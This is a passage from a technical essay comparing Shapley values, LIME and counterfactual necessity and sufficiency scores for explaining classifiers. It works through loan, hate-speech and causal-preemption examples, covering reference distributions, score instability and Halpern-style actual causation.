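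The guarantor doesn't explain why the lender refused her, but it does affect how far she is from approval. With a guarantor, she needs only a higher income to get the loan; without one, she would also need savings. There is therefore some merit in reading the positive Shapley value as a sign that the guarantor pushes her toward approval. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this reading in a similar case, arguing that an irrelevant feature plays no part in either setting or changing the prediction. The Shapley value is misleading if she takes it as an explanation of the refusal.

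The Shapley value is harder to defend in another of their examples, adapted here to lending. A lender checks for savings when people apply online and for a guarantor when they apply at a branch. An applicant who has both applies online and gets the loan. Savings and the online application together guarantee approval, so applying online is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0 because applying online helps people who have only savings as often as it harms people who have only a guarantor. Pearl's coin bet has an average effect of zero for the same reason. Across all applicants, the PN and PS of applying online are both 1/2.

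In Huang and Marques-Silva's most extreme case, an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported several such mismatches, found by searching functions of up to four variables. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that these mismatches can occur with any larger number of features, although some of their constructions work only for odd numbers or only for even numbers.

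This shows that the problem extends beyond tiny models, but not that it is common. For four features, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions give some irrelevant feature a nonzero Shapley value. They describe their bounds as fairly loose, so the true number could be much higher, and they leave how often these mismatches arise to future research. NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend that readers consult the public reviews. Their word "refutation" is too strong for what they prove, which is that Shapley values fail to measure membership in minimal sufficient sets. Nobody derived Shapley values for that purpose, although users may well assume that a feature with a high score belongs to such a set.

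### Words in hate-speech classifiers

Mothilal and colleagues (2021) compared LIME and SHAP on real models with scores related to the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. They estimated these scores by searching for counterfactual cases while changing only one feature or holding only that feature fixed. Chowdhury and colleagues used similar scores on their drilling data and found that LIME or SHAP sometimes ranked one feature above another even though its necessity or sufficiency score was lower. Neither comparison shows which ranking is more useful. A study of hate-speech classifiers provides better evidence because it checks the scores against the classifiers' errors on other sentences.

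*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the sentence "I hate women". A good classifier should treat the word "women" as highly necessary for the hate speech label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, since merely mentioning women is harmless.

A word has no obvious contrast value, so Balkır and colleagues use a language model to supply replacements. They estimate the two scores for each word as follows:

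1. For necessity, mask the word, often along with others, and let the language model fill the gaps. The score is the weighted share of the resulting sentences that the classifier no longer flags. Sentences with fewer replaced words get more weight.
2. For sufficiency, keep the word and mask some of the others. The score is the weighted share of the resulting sentences that the classifier still flags. Sentences with fewer original words get more weight.

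The language model can fill a gap with one to seven words, so "I hate women" might become "I hate surprises". Balkır and colleagues trained it only on harmless text. A model trained on all kinds of text might generate hateful text around the word "women", and the classifier would then be right to flag the sentence for reasons other than that word.

They use Pearl's definitions but, for speed, do not check that each altered sentence meets the definition's condition. Their sufficiency score is therefore closer to LENS sufficiency than to PS, because it holds a word fixed and varies the rest.

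They trained six classifiers on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or abuse in general, then applied the method to them. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of short examples designed to expose particular errors. For one classifier and the sentence "These women disgust me so much", the sufficiency of "women" was 0.30 and the necessity of "disgust" was 0.96. When the sentence was about Muslims, the sufficiency of "Muslims" was 1 and the necessity of "disgust" was 0.20, so the classifier flagged that sentence almost entirely because of the word "Muslims".

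If a word is sufficient by itself, the classifier should also flag harmless sentences that contain it. The table gives the average scores of "Muslims" in hateful sentences and the share of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Dataset and label | SHAP | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
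| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

The two classifiers have similar SHAP values, 0.39 and 0.37, but one flags 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. Their sufficiency scores differ much more, at 0.82 and 0.41. SHAP is still informative here. Over all twelve combinations of classifier and group (women or Muslims), its correlation with the share of harmless sentences flagged is 0.76, compared with 0.95 for sufficiency.

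Necessity helps to predict a different error. A classifier that does not need a group's name to flag a sentence should also flag abuse aimed at other targets. The classifier trained on Founta's abuse labels had the lowest necessity for both "Muslims" and "women", and it flagged 72% of the abusive sentences about individuals and 37% of those about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The one trained on Vidgen's hate labels had the highest necessity for both words and flagged none of these sentences. Some of this difference is intended, since the classifiers were trained on different labels and abuse does not have to target a protected group. Still, a single importance score would not have shown whether a classifier relied on the group's name or on the hostile words around it.

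The sufficiency result is partly built into the method, because keeping "Muslims" and surrounding it with harmless text is much the same test as giving the classifier a harmless sentence about Muslims. This makes the score useful for predicting this error, but it also gives it an advantage over SHAP, which Balkır and colleagues ran with its default settings. A fairer comparison would give SHAP the same harmless replacements. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reporting two scores and how much from choosing better replacement text.

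### What Shapley values do better

The Shapley values of the applicant with all three features, 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, fully divide the 0.625 by which her prediction exceeds the average. PN and PS are not shares of a total. The PNs of the three features among all applicants add up to 2, which has no meaning. For this applicant, savings and the guarantor each have a PN of 0, but the pair has a PN of 1, so one can't get the pair's PN by adding the individual ones.

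The same example shows another advantage of Shapley values. If the form had a fourth entry that the lender ignored, its PN would be 0, the same as that of her savings, so PNs for single features would not distinguish the two. The Shapley value of the ignored entry would be 0 when fair coins supply the replacements, while that of her savings would still be positive. An investigator using PN would have to test combinations of features to see this difference, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

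Shapley values also use the size of a change, whereas PN and PS depend on a threshold. Suppose an applicant has a credit score of 720 and needs 700 for a loan. Without savings her score would be 699, and without a guarantor it would be 400. Both features have a PN of 1, although the guarantor affects her score far more. If the lender lowered its threshold to 690, the PN of savings would fall to 0, but the Shapley values for her score would stay the same. An applicant who only wants to know whether she will get the loan may therefore prefer PN. A developer studying how the score works would lose most of the information with PN.

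PN and PS can rank features differently, whereas Shapley values give a single ranking. In the loan example with fair coins, income ranks first on both PN and PS. If 90% of applicants had high incomes, income would still rank first on PN, with 1 compared with 1/2 for savings. But savings would rank above income on PS, with 0.82 compared with 0.75, because most refused applicants without savings would then have a high income and lack only savings or a guarantor. A user who needs one list, for example to decide which of 200 features to investigate first, would have to choose between the two rankings or find a way to combine them.

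A single ranking can also give a false sense of certainty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof relies on the fact that models can fit the same data about equally well but use the features differently. If two such models rank income and savings in opposite orders, one fixed ranking cannot be faithful to both, whether it is based on Shapley values, PN or PS.

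## How the reference distribution changes the scores

Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps in their sentences with harmless text, which may explain part of their method's advantage over SHAP. PN, PS and LENS sufficiency all depend on similar choices, because an investigator who removes a feature value has to replace it with another and decide whether the other features should change with it.

### Five sources of replacement values

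Suppose that a lender's applicants either have both savings and a guarantor or have neither, and that an independent fair coin decides whether their income is high. The lender uses the familiar rule, A and (B or C), and has refused a woman with a high income but no savings and no guarantor. An investigator keeps her income and her lack of savings, fills in the guarantor entry from elsewhere, and counts how often the lender refuses the resulting application. This share is the LENS sufficiency of the two values for refusal. It depends on where the guarantor entry comes from:

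| Reference distribution | Source of the guarantor entry | Question | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One chosen case, such as an applicant with everything | Would these two values lead to refusal in that case? | 0 |
| Marginal | Any past applicant | How does the program respond to these two entries, whatever the rest of the form contains? | 1/2 |
| Conditional | Past applicants with a high income and no savings | What do these two values reveal about the decision? | 1 |
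| Causal | A causal model in which the investigator has set income and savings | What would happen if people came to have these two values? | 1 or 1/2 |
| Contrastive | Approved applicants | Would these two values have cost successful applicants their loans? | 0 |

A fixed baseline requires only one run of the model for each set of features, but the choice of baseline can determine the result. If the investigator had used an applicant with nothing, the share would have been 1 instead of 0. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues on Integrated Gradients, in which changing the baseline from zeros to average values could reverse the signs of most features' scores for the same prediction.

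For a marginal reference, the investigator copies the missing entries from randomly chosen records, regardless of the values she has held fixed. For a conditional reference, she uses only records that share those values. With many features, there are soon no such records, so she has to estimate what they would look like. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to do this. Aas and colleagues fit a multivariate normal distribution or a copula, and Frye and colleagues train a generative model.

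A causal reference requires a causal model, in which the investigator sets the fixed features and lets the others change in response. If relatives act as guarantors only because the applicant has savings, nobody without savings has a guarantor, and the share refused is 1. If wealthy parents provide the savings and sign as guarantors, removing the savings leaves the guarantor in place, and the share refused is 1/2.

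A contrastive reference restricts the comparison to cases with the opposite decision, as Watson and colleagues do in several experiments. Pearl's PS is contrastive by definition because it is calculated only over refused applicants who lack the feature.

The word "interventional" is ambiguous unless a report defines it. Sarpong and Commey use it for the marginal reference, because the investigator sets the model's inputs. Watson and colleagues use it for a reference in which the other features respond causally.

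### Savings under three kinds of dependence

PN and PS can change even if the lender's rule does not. In each row below, fair coin flips determine income and savings, and the rows differ only in how the guarantor relates to savings.

| Guarantor | PN of savings | PS of savings | PNS of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of savings | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Always matches savings but does not respond to them | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
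| Signs because the applicant has savings | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If applicants with savings always have a guarantor and those without savings never do, every approved applicant has a high income, savings and a guarantor. If changing an applicant's savings does not change whether they have a guarantor, all of these applicants would still get their loans without savings, so PN is 0. Half of the refused applicants without savings have a high income and would get a loan if they had savings, so PS is 1/2.

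If the guarantor signs because of the savings, an applicant who loses the savings also loses the guarantor. Every approved applicant would then be refused, so PN is 1. PS stays at 1/2 because savings still help exactly those with a high income. The decision now depends on savings for everyone with a high income, so PNS rises to 1/2.

PNS is the same whether having a guarantor is independent of having savings or always coincides with it. In both populations, the decision depends on savings for people with a high income and no guarantor, who make up a quarter of the total. Half of these people have savings in the first population, and none do in the second. A bank that monitored only PNS would not notice that none of its current borrowers depended on their savings any more.

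The two populations in which savings and guarantor match produce identical records, so an investigator who edits only the savings entry would report a PN of 0 for both. If guarantors respond to savings, that 0 correctly describes the lender's program, but relying on it would be dangerous for a borrower who plans to spend her savings. The investigator can identify which population she has only with outside knowledge, such as the diagram that LEWIS requires.

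For the applicant with all three features, the Shapley value of savings also does not distinguish the two matching populations. It is 1/6 in both, whether the value function is marginal, conditional or causal. Adding savings first raises the expected prediction from 1/4 to 1/2, and adding them after income alone raises it from 1/2 to 1. Adding them after the guarantor has no effect. The value is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/6. The value functions agree because once we hold either her savings or her guarantor fixed, the other has no effect on the decision.

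This figure is correct if the investigator copies all missing entries from the same record. If she took each entry from a different record, she would break the match between savings and guarantor, and the marginal Shapley value would fall to 1/12.

The value functions disagree about the refused woman with a high income and nothing else:

| Value function | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
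| Marginal | 0.167 | −0.208 | −0.208 |
| Conditional | 0.083 | −0.167 | −0.167 |
| Causal, if the guarantor responds to savings | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |

If the guarantor does not respond to savings, the causal Shapley values equal the marginal ones. Causal Shapley values can therefore depend on whether the guarantor responds, although for the applicant with all three features they happen to be the same either way.

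### A replacement word and a loan applicant

When Watson and colleagues applied LENS to a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, they had to choose what to replace words with. The network had wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. A common practice is to replace a word with a marker that stands for any unknown word. But this network labelled the marker itself as positive, so the marker could not serve as a negative comparison. Watson and colleagues used the word "plate" instead.

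With "plate" as the replacement, the words "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and replacing any one of them made the label negative. Anchors, which alters words at random, gave a rule with only two words. Both results can be correct because the methods compare the review with different alternatives.

In the first review, the word "forget" is necessary by comparison with "plate", an arbitrary choice. Watson and colleagues report no results for other negative words, so it is unclear how much the explanation depends on "plate". The network correctly labelled a second review as negative, so the unknown-word marker was a suitable contrast there. LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough to keep the negative label, while Anchors returned a rule of six words.

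Their other example is a 23-year-old man from the German Credit dataset whom the classifier rated as a bad risk. They compared him with 100 customers rated as good risks and asked which changes could reverse his rating. They first let every feature vary independently, then used a structural causal model to pass the effects of each change on to other features.

| Independent features | Cost | Causal model | Cost |
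|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled job | 1 | Age 24 | 0.07 |
| No checking account entry | 1 | Female | 1 |
| Loan of 30 months instead of 45 | 1.25 | Highly skilled job | 1 |
| Age 34 and no savings entry | 1.84 | Rented housing | 1 |
| Age 65 and owning a home | 4.23 | No savings entry | 1 |

Causal sampling made the smallest change much smaller and removed the two combinations. Watson and colleagues explain that causal sampling favours attributes that come early in the causal diagram, because changing one of them can alter several others.

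Turning 24, however, would probably not help this man much. The threshold for LENS sufficiency was 0, so a change could count as sufficient even if it rarely reversed the rating. When a change affects other attributes, the procedure redraws those attributes with new random noise. Some redrawn versions of him may therefore get a good rating by chance, with the extra year contributing little. Pearl's counterfactual would keep the noise inferred from his actual case. The example shows that causal sampling can change the recommendations, but not that the new ones are better. Several of the new ones, such as being female, are not actions.

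### Should replacements respect the relationships among features?

Researchers have debated the choice of reference distribution mostly in connection with Shapley values. The best-known defence of breaking the dependence between features is *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts one of the main arguments for doing so, which is that a feature the model never uses always has a Shapley value of 0 under marginal sampling but can have a nonzero value under conditional sampling.

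Suppose a lender looks only at savings, in a population where people have savings if and only if they have a guarantor. For an approved applicant, marginal sampling gives savings a Shapley value of 1/2 and the guarantor 0. Conditional sampling gives each of them 1/4, because having a guarantor implies having savings. An auditor who relied on the conditional values might wrongly accuse the lender of considering guarantors.

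Marginal sampling also has a causal justification. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it shows how the prediction function's output changes under an intervention on its inputs. Here, the intervention is to edit some entries on the form and leave the others unchanged.

Aas and colleagues favor conditional sampling, which draws replacement values that are consistent with the values held fixed. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional Shapley values, credits them as the first to point out that the usual calculation ignores dependence between features. Frye and colleagues object that marginal sampling tests the model on impossible combinations of values. Defenders of conditional sampling can also accept that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use, since a conditional Shapley value measures how knowing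 a feature's value changes the expected prediction, not whether the model uses that feature.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) propose letting the other features respond causally to a change in one feature, an effect they say even methods with a strong causal motivation often ignore. Their Shapley values measure a feature's total effect on the prediction, which the researchers can split into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other features. For the lender that looks only at savings, the guarantor gets 0 if savings cause the guarantor to sign, and 1/4 if having a guarantor causes people to save.

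As in the dispute over LEWIS, the right sampling method depends on the question. Marginal sampling suits questions about the lender's program, causal sampling suits advice about an applicant's life, and conditional sampling suits predicting a decision from part of a form. Conditional sampling is the weakest basis for saying what is responsible for the decision, because it can credit a feature that influences neither the program nor the other features. The guarantor in this example is such a feature if wealthy parents are the reason that savings and guarantor match.

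Current software mostly defaults to marginal sampling. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that this is the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for models built from decision trees. Sarpong and Commey recommend this default for tabular data, but also recommend discussing conditional values when features have a meaningful structural relationship.

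Causal sampling is harder to automate. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an algorithm to infer the causal diagram from data, but no algorithm could determine from records alone whether the guarantor responds to savings in the matching populations.

### What happens on unrealistic inputs

When savings and guarantor always match, deleting only the savings entry from an approved application produces a form unlike any in the records. The resulting PN depends on how the model treats a kind of applicant that it has never seen. Four different rules make the same decisions about every real applicant in this population, but editing the savings entry gives them different scores:

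| Rule | PN of savings | PS of savings |
|---|---|---|
| A and (B or C) | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B and C | 1 | 0 |

A classifier trained on these records could have learned any of the four rules, since nothing in the records favors one over the others. If the guarantor instead changes along with savings, the calculation uses only forms that occur in the records, so all four rules have a PN of 1 and a PS of 1/2.

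This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a PN of 0 as a finding about lending, but less so for someone who wants to understand the program. The four rules would treat an applicant with a guarantor and no savings differently if one ever appeared, and only a test on unrealistic forms can show this in advance.

The difficulty is greater for images, because blanking out part of a picture nearly always produces an unusual image. Sarpong and Commey cite Hooker and colleagues, who argue that a prediction may change after such an edit because the model handles unfamiliar pictures badly, rather than because the missing part was important. A high PN for an image patch could therefore mean only that the model predicts poorly when a picture contains a grey square.

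Hooker and colleagues propose removing the supposedly important features from the training data, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with features missing, unfamiliarity with such images no longer explains the fall. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and the test measures whether the features contain information necessary for accurate prediction, which may differ from the information the original model used.

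### Manipulating the comparison

A dishonest lender can exploit explanation methods that rely on unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey recount that Slack and colleagues showed a model can discriminate among real cases while LIME and SHAP produce explanations that look harmless. The model detects the artificial inputs that these methods generate and responds to them differently, so most of the explanation describes behaviour that no real applicant encounters.

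PN for a single feature should be harder to manipulate in this way when the feature is only loosely related to the others, because a real form with one changed entry still looks real. PN offers little protection when features are as closely related as savings and guarantor are in the matching populations.

Someone can also deceive an auditor by manipulating the reference cases without changing the model. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and colleagues showing that tampering with these cases, called background data in SHAP, can substantially distort SHAP's explanations. Suppose that applicants have each of the three features independently with probability 1/2, and that the lender gives an auditor genuine records, but only of applicants who have guarantors. For the applicant with all three features, the Shapley value of savings falls from 0.083 to 0. Within this sample, PN for savings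 also falls from 1/2 to 0 and PS from 1/3 to 0, so savings look irrelevant on all three measures.

An auditor can best protect herself by choosing the cases, or at least by comparing them with the population they are supposed to represent. *RelShap* maintains that the choice between training data and the full dataset has a negligible effect as long as their distributions are similar. On this view, an auditor should worry more about whether someone has selected her records than about which records she has.

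Scores can also shift without any deception. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares two artificial datasets that differ only in how the features relate to the outcome in one distant group. At a point far from that group, SHAP gave a feature a positive value in one dataset and a negative value in the other. We should expect such a change when the comparison includes the distant group and the model's predictions for that group differ, though *VARSHAP* treats it as a flaw. An investigator who wants a local answer can choose a nearby contrast value. The experiment changed the model as well as the data, so it does not measure the effect of the reference distribution alone.

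### How much the scores vary in practice

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP's rankings change with a new background sample. They kept the model and the prediction fixed and drew five samples of 100 training cases each. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, two runs on a neural network ranked different features first 43% of the time. On German Credit, the figure was 4%.

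The Shapley values changed little, but a small change is enough to reorder features with similar Shapley values. For one German Credit customer whom the model rated as a bad risk with 94% confidence, two runs produced lists of the top three features with no feature in common. A bank that told him the three main reasons for the decision could have given him three different reasons from another run.

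Hwang and colleagues could not control every source of randomness in SHAP, so they do not attribute all of this variation to the background sample. For the Give Me Some Credit dataset, though, their calculation covered every subset of the ten features, so the background sample is the most likely cause. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced how often two runs disagreed about the top three features from 49% to 19%.

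Hwang and colleagues also tested a common shortcut, which summarises the training data with a few typical cases found by K-means clustering. The rankings became much more stable, but often moved away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, compared with only 6% for random samples. They point out that such a summary defines a different reference distribution. Consistent scores are therefore not evidence that the investigator has used the reference she intended.

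On a diabetes dataset, conditional Shapley values were slightly more stable than marginal ones. Two runs on a neural network gave different top features 5.2% of the time with conditional sampling and 7.1% with marginal sampling. The conditional calculation used 1,000 random draws and the marginal one used 100 background cases, so conditioning may not have caused the difference.

Other researchers have found less variation. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), which applies SHAP to models of a cement substitute, reports very similar values and rankings with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background cases. These rankings were for the whole dataset, where fluctuations in the explanations of individual predictions can cancel out, so those explanations could still be unstable.

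How features are grouped may also affect how much the scores change with the background set. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) varied only the background set, ten times for one case from each of four time-series datasets. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, was the most sensitive of the methods tested, while a method that scores groups of related variables over stretches of time was consistently stable. One case per dataset is weak evidence, but grouping related features plausibly helps because the investigator then replaces them together.

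Most of these experiments measure sampling error, which an investigator can reduce by drawing more cases. But more cases would not determine whether the PN of savings is 0 or 1 in the matching populations, because those scores depend on different assumptions about what guarantors would do.

### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It includes the reference distribution, the value function, the number of samples and the method's known weaknesses in the study's setting. They consider dependence on a baseline a failure only if researchers hide which baseline they used or present the result as the only correct one.

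PN and PS need some further details, because they depend on a contrast and on a condition. The framework of Urbaniak and colleagues makes one of these details explicit by requiring the user to specify a distribution of alternative values before computing a score. A useful report of PN, PS or LENS sufficiency would state:

- the outcome, the feature value and its contrast value, including any distribution over several contrasts;
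- which cases the score averages over, who selected them, and whether they all had a particular decision;
- whether the other features stay fixed, take random values or respond causally, with the causal model if there is one;
- how many cases the investigator drew, and how much the score changes with a new sample;
- how many of the altered inputs resemble real ones.

A report of the scores should also give PN and PS separately, since PNS can stay the same when both change. If every applicant with savings has a guarantor and no other applicant does, a bank could write: "Our borrowers with savings would all keep their loans if we deleted only the savings entry, but they would all lose them if their guarantors also withdrew. Our records contain no applicant with a guarantor but no savings, so we have not seen how the program treats one."

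## Features whose influence was blocked in the case at hand

PN, PS and PNS compare the outcome with and without a feature value, but they do not record how the decision was made. Urbaniak and colleagues object that these probabilities can therefore attribute a decision to a feature that played no part in it. Their example is a strict version of their bank, which checks men's credit but refuses every woman without checking hers. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. The natural explanation is that she is a woman, because the bank never looked at her credit.

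Changing one feature at a time does not support that explanation. If Alice were a man, the bank would check her credit and refuse her because of it. If she had good credit, the bank would still refuse her without looking at it. PN is therefore 0 for each feature. Changing both would get her the loan, but blaming the pair treats her credit and her gender as equally responsible.

This is a case of preemption, in which one potential cause produces the outcome and blocks another that would otherwise have produced it. In a standard example, someone stabs and poisons Jim, who dies of the wound before the poison takes effect. The stabbing killed him, even though he would have died without it. Savings and a guarantor can also substitute for each other, but neither blocks the other.

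### Alice's scores when checks are random

The probabilistic version is the bank that refused Bob, which checks 90% of men and 20% of women and refuses the rest. Half of all applicants are women, and half of each sex have good credit. Applicants with bad credit fail the check. The approval rates after a check are:

| | Passes the check | Fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 100% | 5% |
| Woman | 90% | 0% |

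The outcome to explain is Alice's refusal. Her individual scores hold her other feature fixed:

- As a man with bad credit, she would get the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.
- As a woman with good credit, she would get it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The bank refuses every woman with bad credit, so each feature's PN equals its PNS. The value for credit is 0.18, four times the value of 0.045 for gender.

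This result is less damaging than it looks, because the calculation does not use the fact that the bank never checked Alice. It averages over all women with bad credit, and the bank checks a fifth of them. The whole 0.18 comes from those women, who fail the check but nine in ten of whom would have got the loan with good credit.

Shapley values also rank credit first. Urbaniak and colleagues used SHAP to explain the probability of refusal from these two features, and report 0.174 for credit and 0.107 for gender. They attribute the ranking partly to correlation, but gender and credit are independent in this model. Credit ranks higher because it makes more difference to the approval rate, both on average and when the other feature is held at Alice's value.

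The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues are identical here, because neither feature affects the other. With a third feature, whether the applicant failed a check, the causal Shapley values are 0.176 for credit, 0.097 for gender and 0.007 for the failed check. Ordinary SHAP is undefined in that case if it draws each missing feature independently, because it then requires a prediction for an applicant with good credit who failed the check, and no such applicant can exist.

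### Why conditioning is not enough

Urbaniak and colleagues test whether conditioning on more of what happened solves the problem. They condition the PNS of each feature on the other feature, which leaves the scores at 0.045 and 0.18, and conclude that conditioning does not solve it. However, they do not condition on the missing check.

Suppose the bank draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and checks a woman if the number is below 0.2 and a man if it is below 0.9. If the bank did not check Alice, her number was at least 0.2. It still would not have checked her if she had good credit, so the PN of credit is 0. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 and then approved her with probability 0.05, so the PN of gender is about 0.044.

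Conditioning on the missing check therefore puts the features in the intuitive order, but leaves gender with almost no responsibility for the refusal. In the strict version of the bank, the PN of gender remains 0 because the intervention recomputes the step that the bank had skipped. When the intervention changes Alice's gender to male, the bank runs the check, Alice fails it, and the bank refuses her on grounds that played no part in the actual refusal. Conditioning cannot prevent this, because it only selects the case from which the intervention starts.

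### Holding a step at its actual value

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern offers a remedy in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). An investigator may hold selected variables at the values they actually had while changing the suspected cause. Urbaniak and colleagues call these variables witnesses. A set of feature values is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

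1. The feature values and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some choice of witnesses, changing the features while holding the witnesses at their actual values changes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the strict version, the useful witness is whether Alice failed a check. She never had one, so she did not fail. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, the bank approves the loan. Changing only her credit does not reverse the decision, whichever witnesses we choose. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, and her credit is not.

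The imagined applicant is a man with bad credit who does not fail his check, a combination that is impossible under the bank's rules. He is useful only for separating the direct effect of gender from its effect through the check. The result does not show how the bank would treat a real man with Alice's credit.

Halpern's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, and the answer is yes if at least one suitable choice of witnesses exists. Finding one can require trying every subset of the intermediate variables, and each additional variable doubles the number of subsets.

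### Averaging over the choices

Urbaniak and colleagues replace this search with an average, which they call Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI). A computer estimates it by repeating these steps:

1. Draw the model's noise.
2. Draw a set of features to change, which must include the feature of interest, and a set of witnesses to hold.
3. Draw alternative values for the features in the set.
4. Run the model twice with the same noise and the same witnesses, once with the features at their actual values and once with the alternatives.
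5. Score the two results. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score can be 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not, and 0 otherwise.

A feature's PCI is its average score multiplied by how often the feature would be among those changed. With one binary feature and no witnesses, this scoring rule gives PNS.

For Alice, the possible changes are to gender, credit or both, and the only witness is whether she failed a check. The table gives the probability that each change would get her the loan.

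| Change | Recomputing the check result | Holding the check result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| Credit | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The 0.71 for gender comes mostly from the 70% of cases in which the bank would check Alice as a man but not as a woman. In those cases, holding the result at "did not fail" guarantees her the loan. In another 20%, the bank did check her, and holding her failure fixed leaves a 5% chance of approval, which adds 0.01.

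If all six combinations are equally likely, gender's PCI is the sum of the four entries in which gender changes, divided by six, which is 0.394. The same calculation for credit gives 0.298. Urbaniak and colleagues report 0.263 and 0.199, which also rank gender first. Their values differ because their worked example averages over the sets separately for the two runs, while their definition uses the same sets for both.

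The ranking depends on how often the user holds the check result fixed. If she did so in fewer than about 16% of draws, instead of half, credit would rank first again. The paper's recommended default, which allows every intermediate variable to be a witness, works in this example. If all combinations are equally likely, gender scores 0.21 and credit 0.14.

PCI also gives the unchecked feature a surprisingly high score. If we restrict the noise to cases in which the bank did not check Alice's credit, her credit could not have influenced the refusal and its PN is 0, but its PCI is still about 0.29. That score comes entirely from changing credit and gender together, when the change in gender produces the effect. Halpern's third condition would exclude the pair, but PCI lacks such a condition. Urbaniak and colleagues want a preempted cause to keep some responsibility because the preemption might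 have failed, but that does not justify this score, since here the preemption certainly succeeded. A user can avoid the problem by changing only one feature at a time.

Urbaniak and colleagues find a similar result in a puzzle about a desert traveller. One enemy poisons his water and another empties his canteen. If he drinks first and dies of the poison, Pearl's probability of actual causation, the probability that a yes-or-no test of actual causation holds, is 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the other enemy. PCI gives them 1/3 and 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues see the smaller figure as useful information about a dormant cause. In a variant with unreliable poison, the traveller dies of thirst, but the poisoner still scores 1/8. They acknowledge that this score does not reflect any responsibility for the death. The score is above zero because the calculation lets the other enemy's action vary.

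### What the user must supply

PCI needs a full structural causal model, whereas LEWIS uses only records and a diagram. Users can't detect an error in PCI's causal model from its scores.

The user must also choose:

- which features are suspects and which variables can be witnesses, with a probability for each combination;
- a distribution of alternative values, which for a continuous feature such as income should exclude values too close to the actual one;
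- a rule for scoring the two runs, such as the distance of each result from the actual outcome.

Stating these choices explicitly lets others challenge them. But Urbaniak and colleagues admit that a user with no firm view about which combinations are plausible has no principled default, and that a bad choice can change which features score highest without warning.

### Evidence for the method

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a set of features has a positive score for a given noise value exactly when it meets Halpern's first two conditions. Keeping only the smallest such sets then gives his actual causes, but this filtering requires the user to go through the sets again, which PCI was meant to avoid.

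They also tested PCI on a simulated outcome that adds up several contributions. Some always count, two compete so that only the larger counts, and a gate switches another off about half the time. One more variable has no effect and serves as a baseline. PCI passed ten checks, including scoring an active cause above a preempted one. The researchers had considered twelve, but the other two did not clear their threshold for sampling error. One of those two compared the gated variable's score when the gate is closed with its score when the gate is open. That check is the closest to Alice's case, so "ten out of ten" overstates the support for PCI's treatment of preemption.

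A test of PCI on larger problems used an enlarged version of a puzzle in which two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone shatters it before the second arrives. An exact search through all subsets ran out of time at about 17 variables. A version of PCI that measures only necessity reached roughly 73–145 variables, with a limit of 60 minutes for each problem size. The paper's introduction reports a correct-attribution rate of 0.85 at up to 89 variables, while its overview of the results gives the limit as about 60 variables.

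Trying every subset is a weak baseline, since the paper mentions tools by Ibrahim and Pretschner that treat the search as an optimization problem. In the worst case, where only one combination of witnesses reveals a cause, finding it by random sampling takes about as much work as trying them all.

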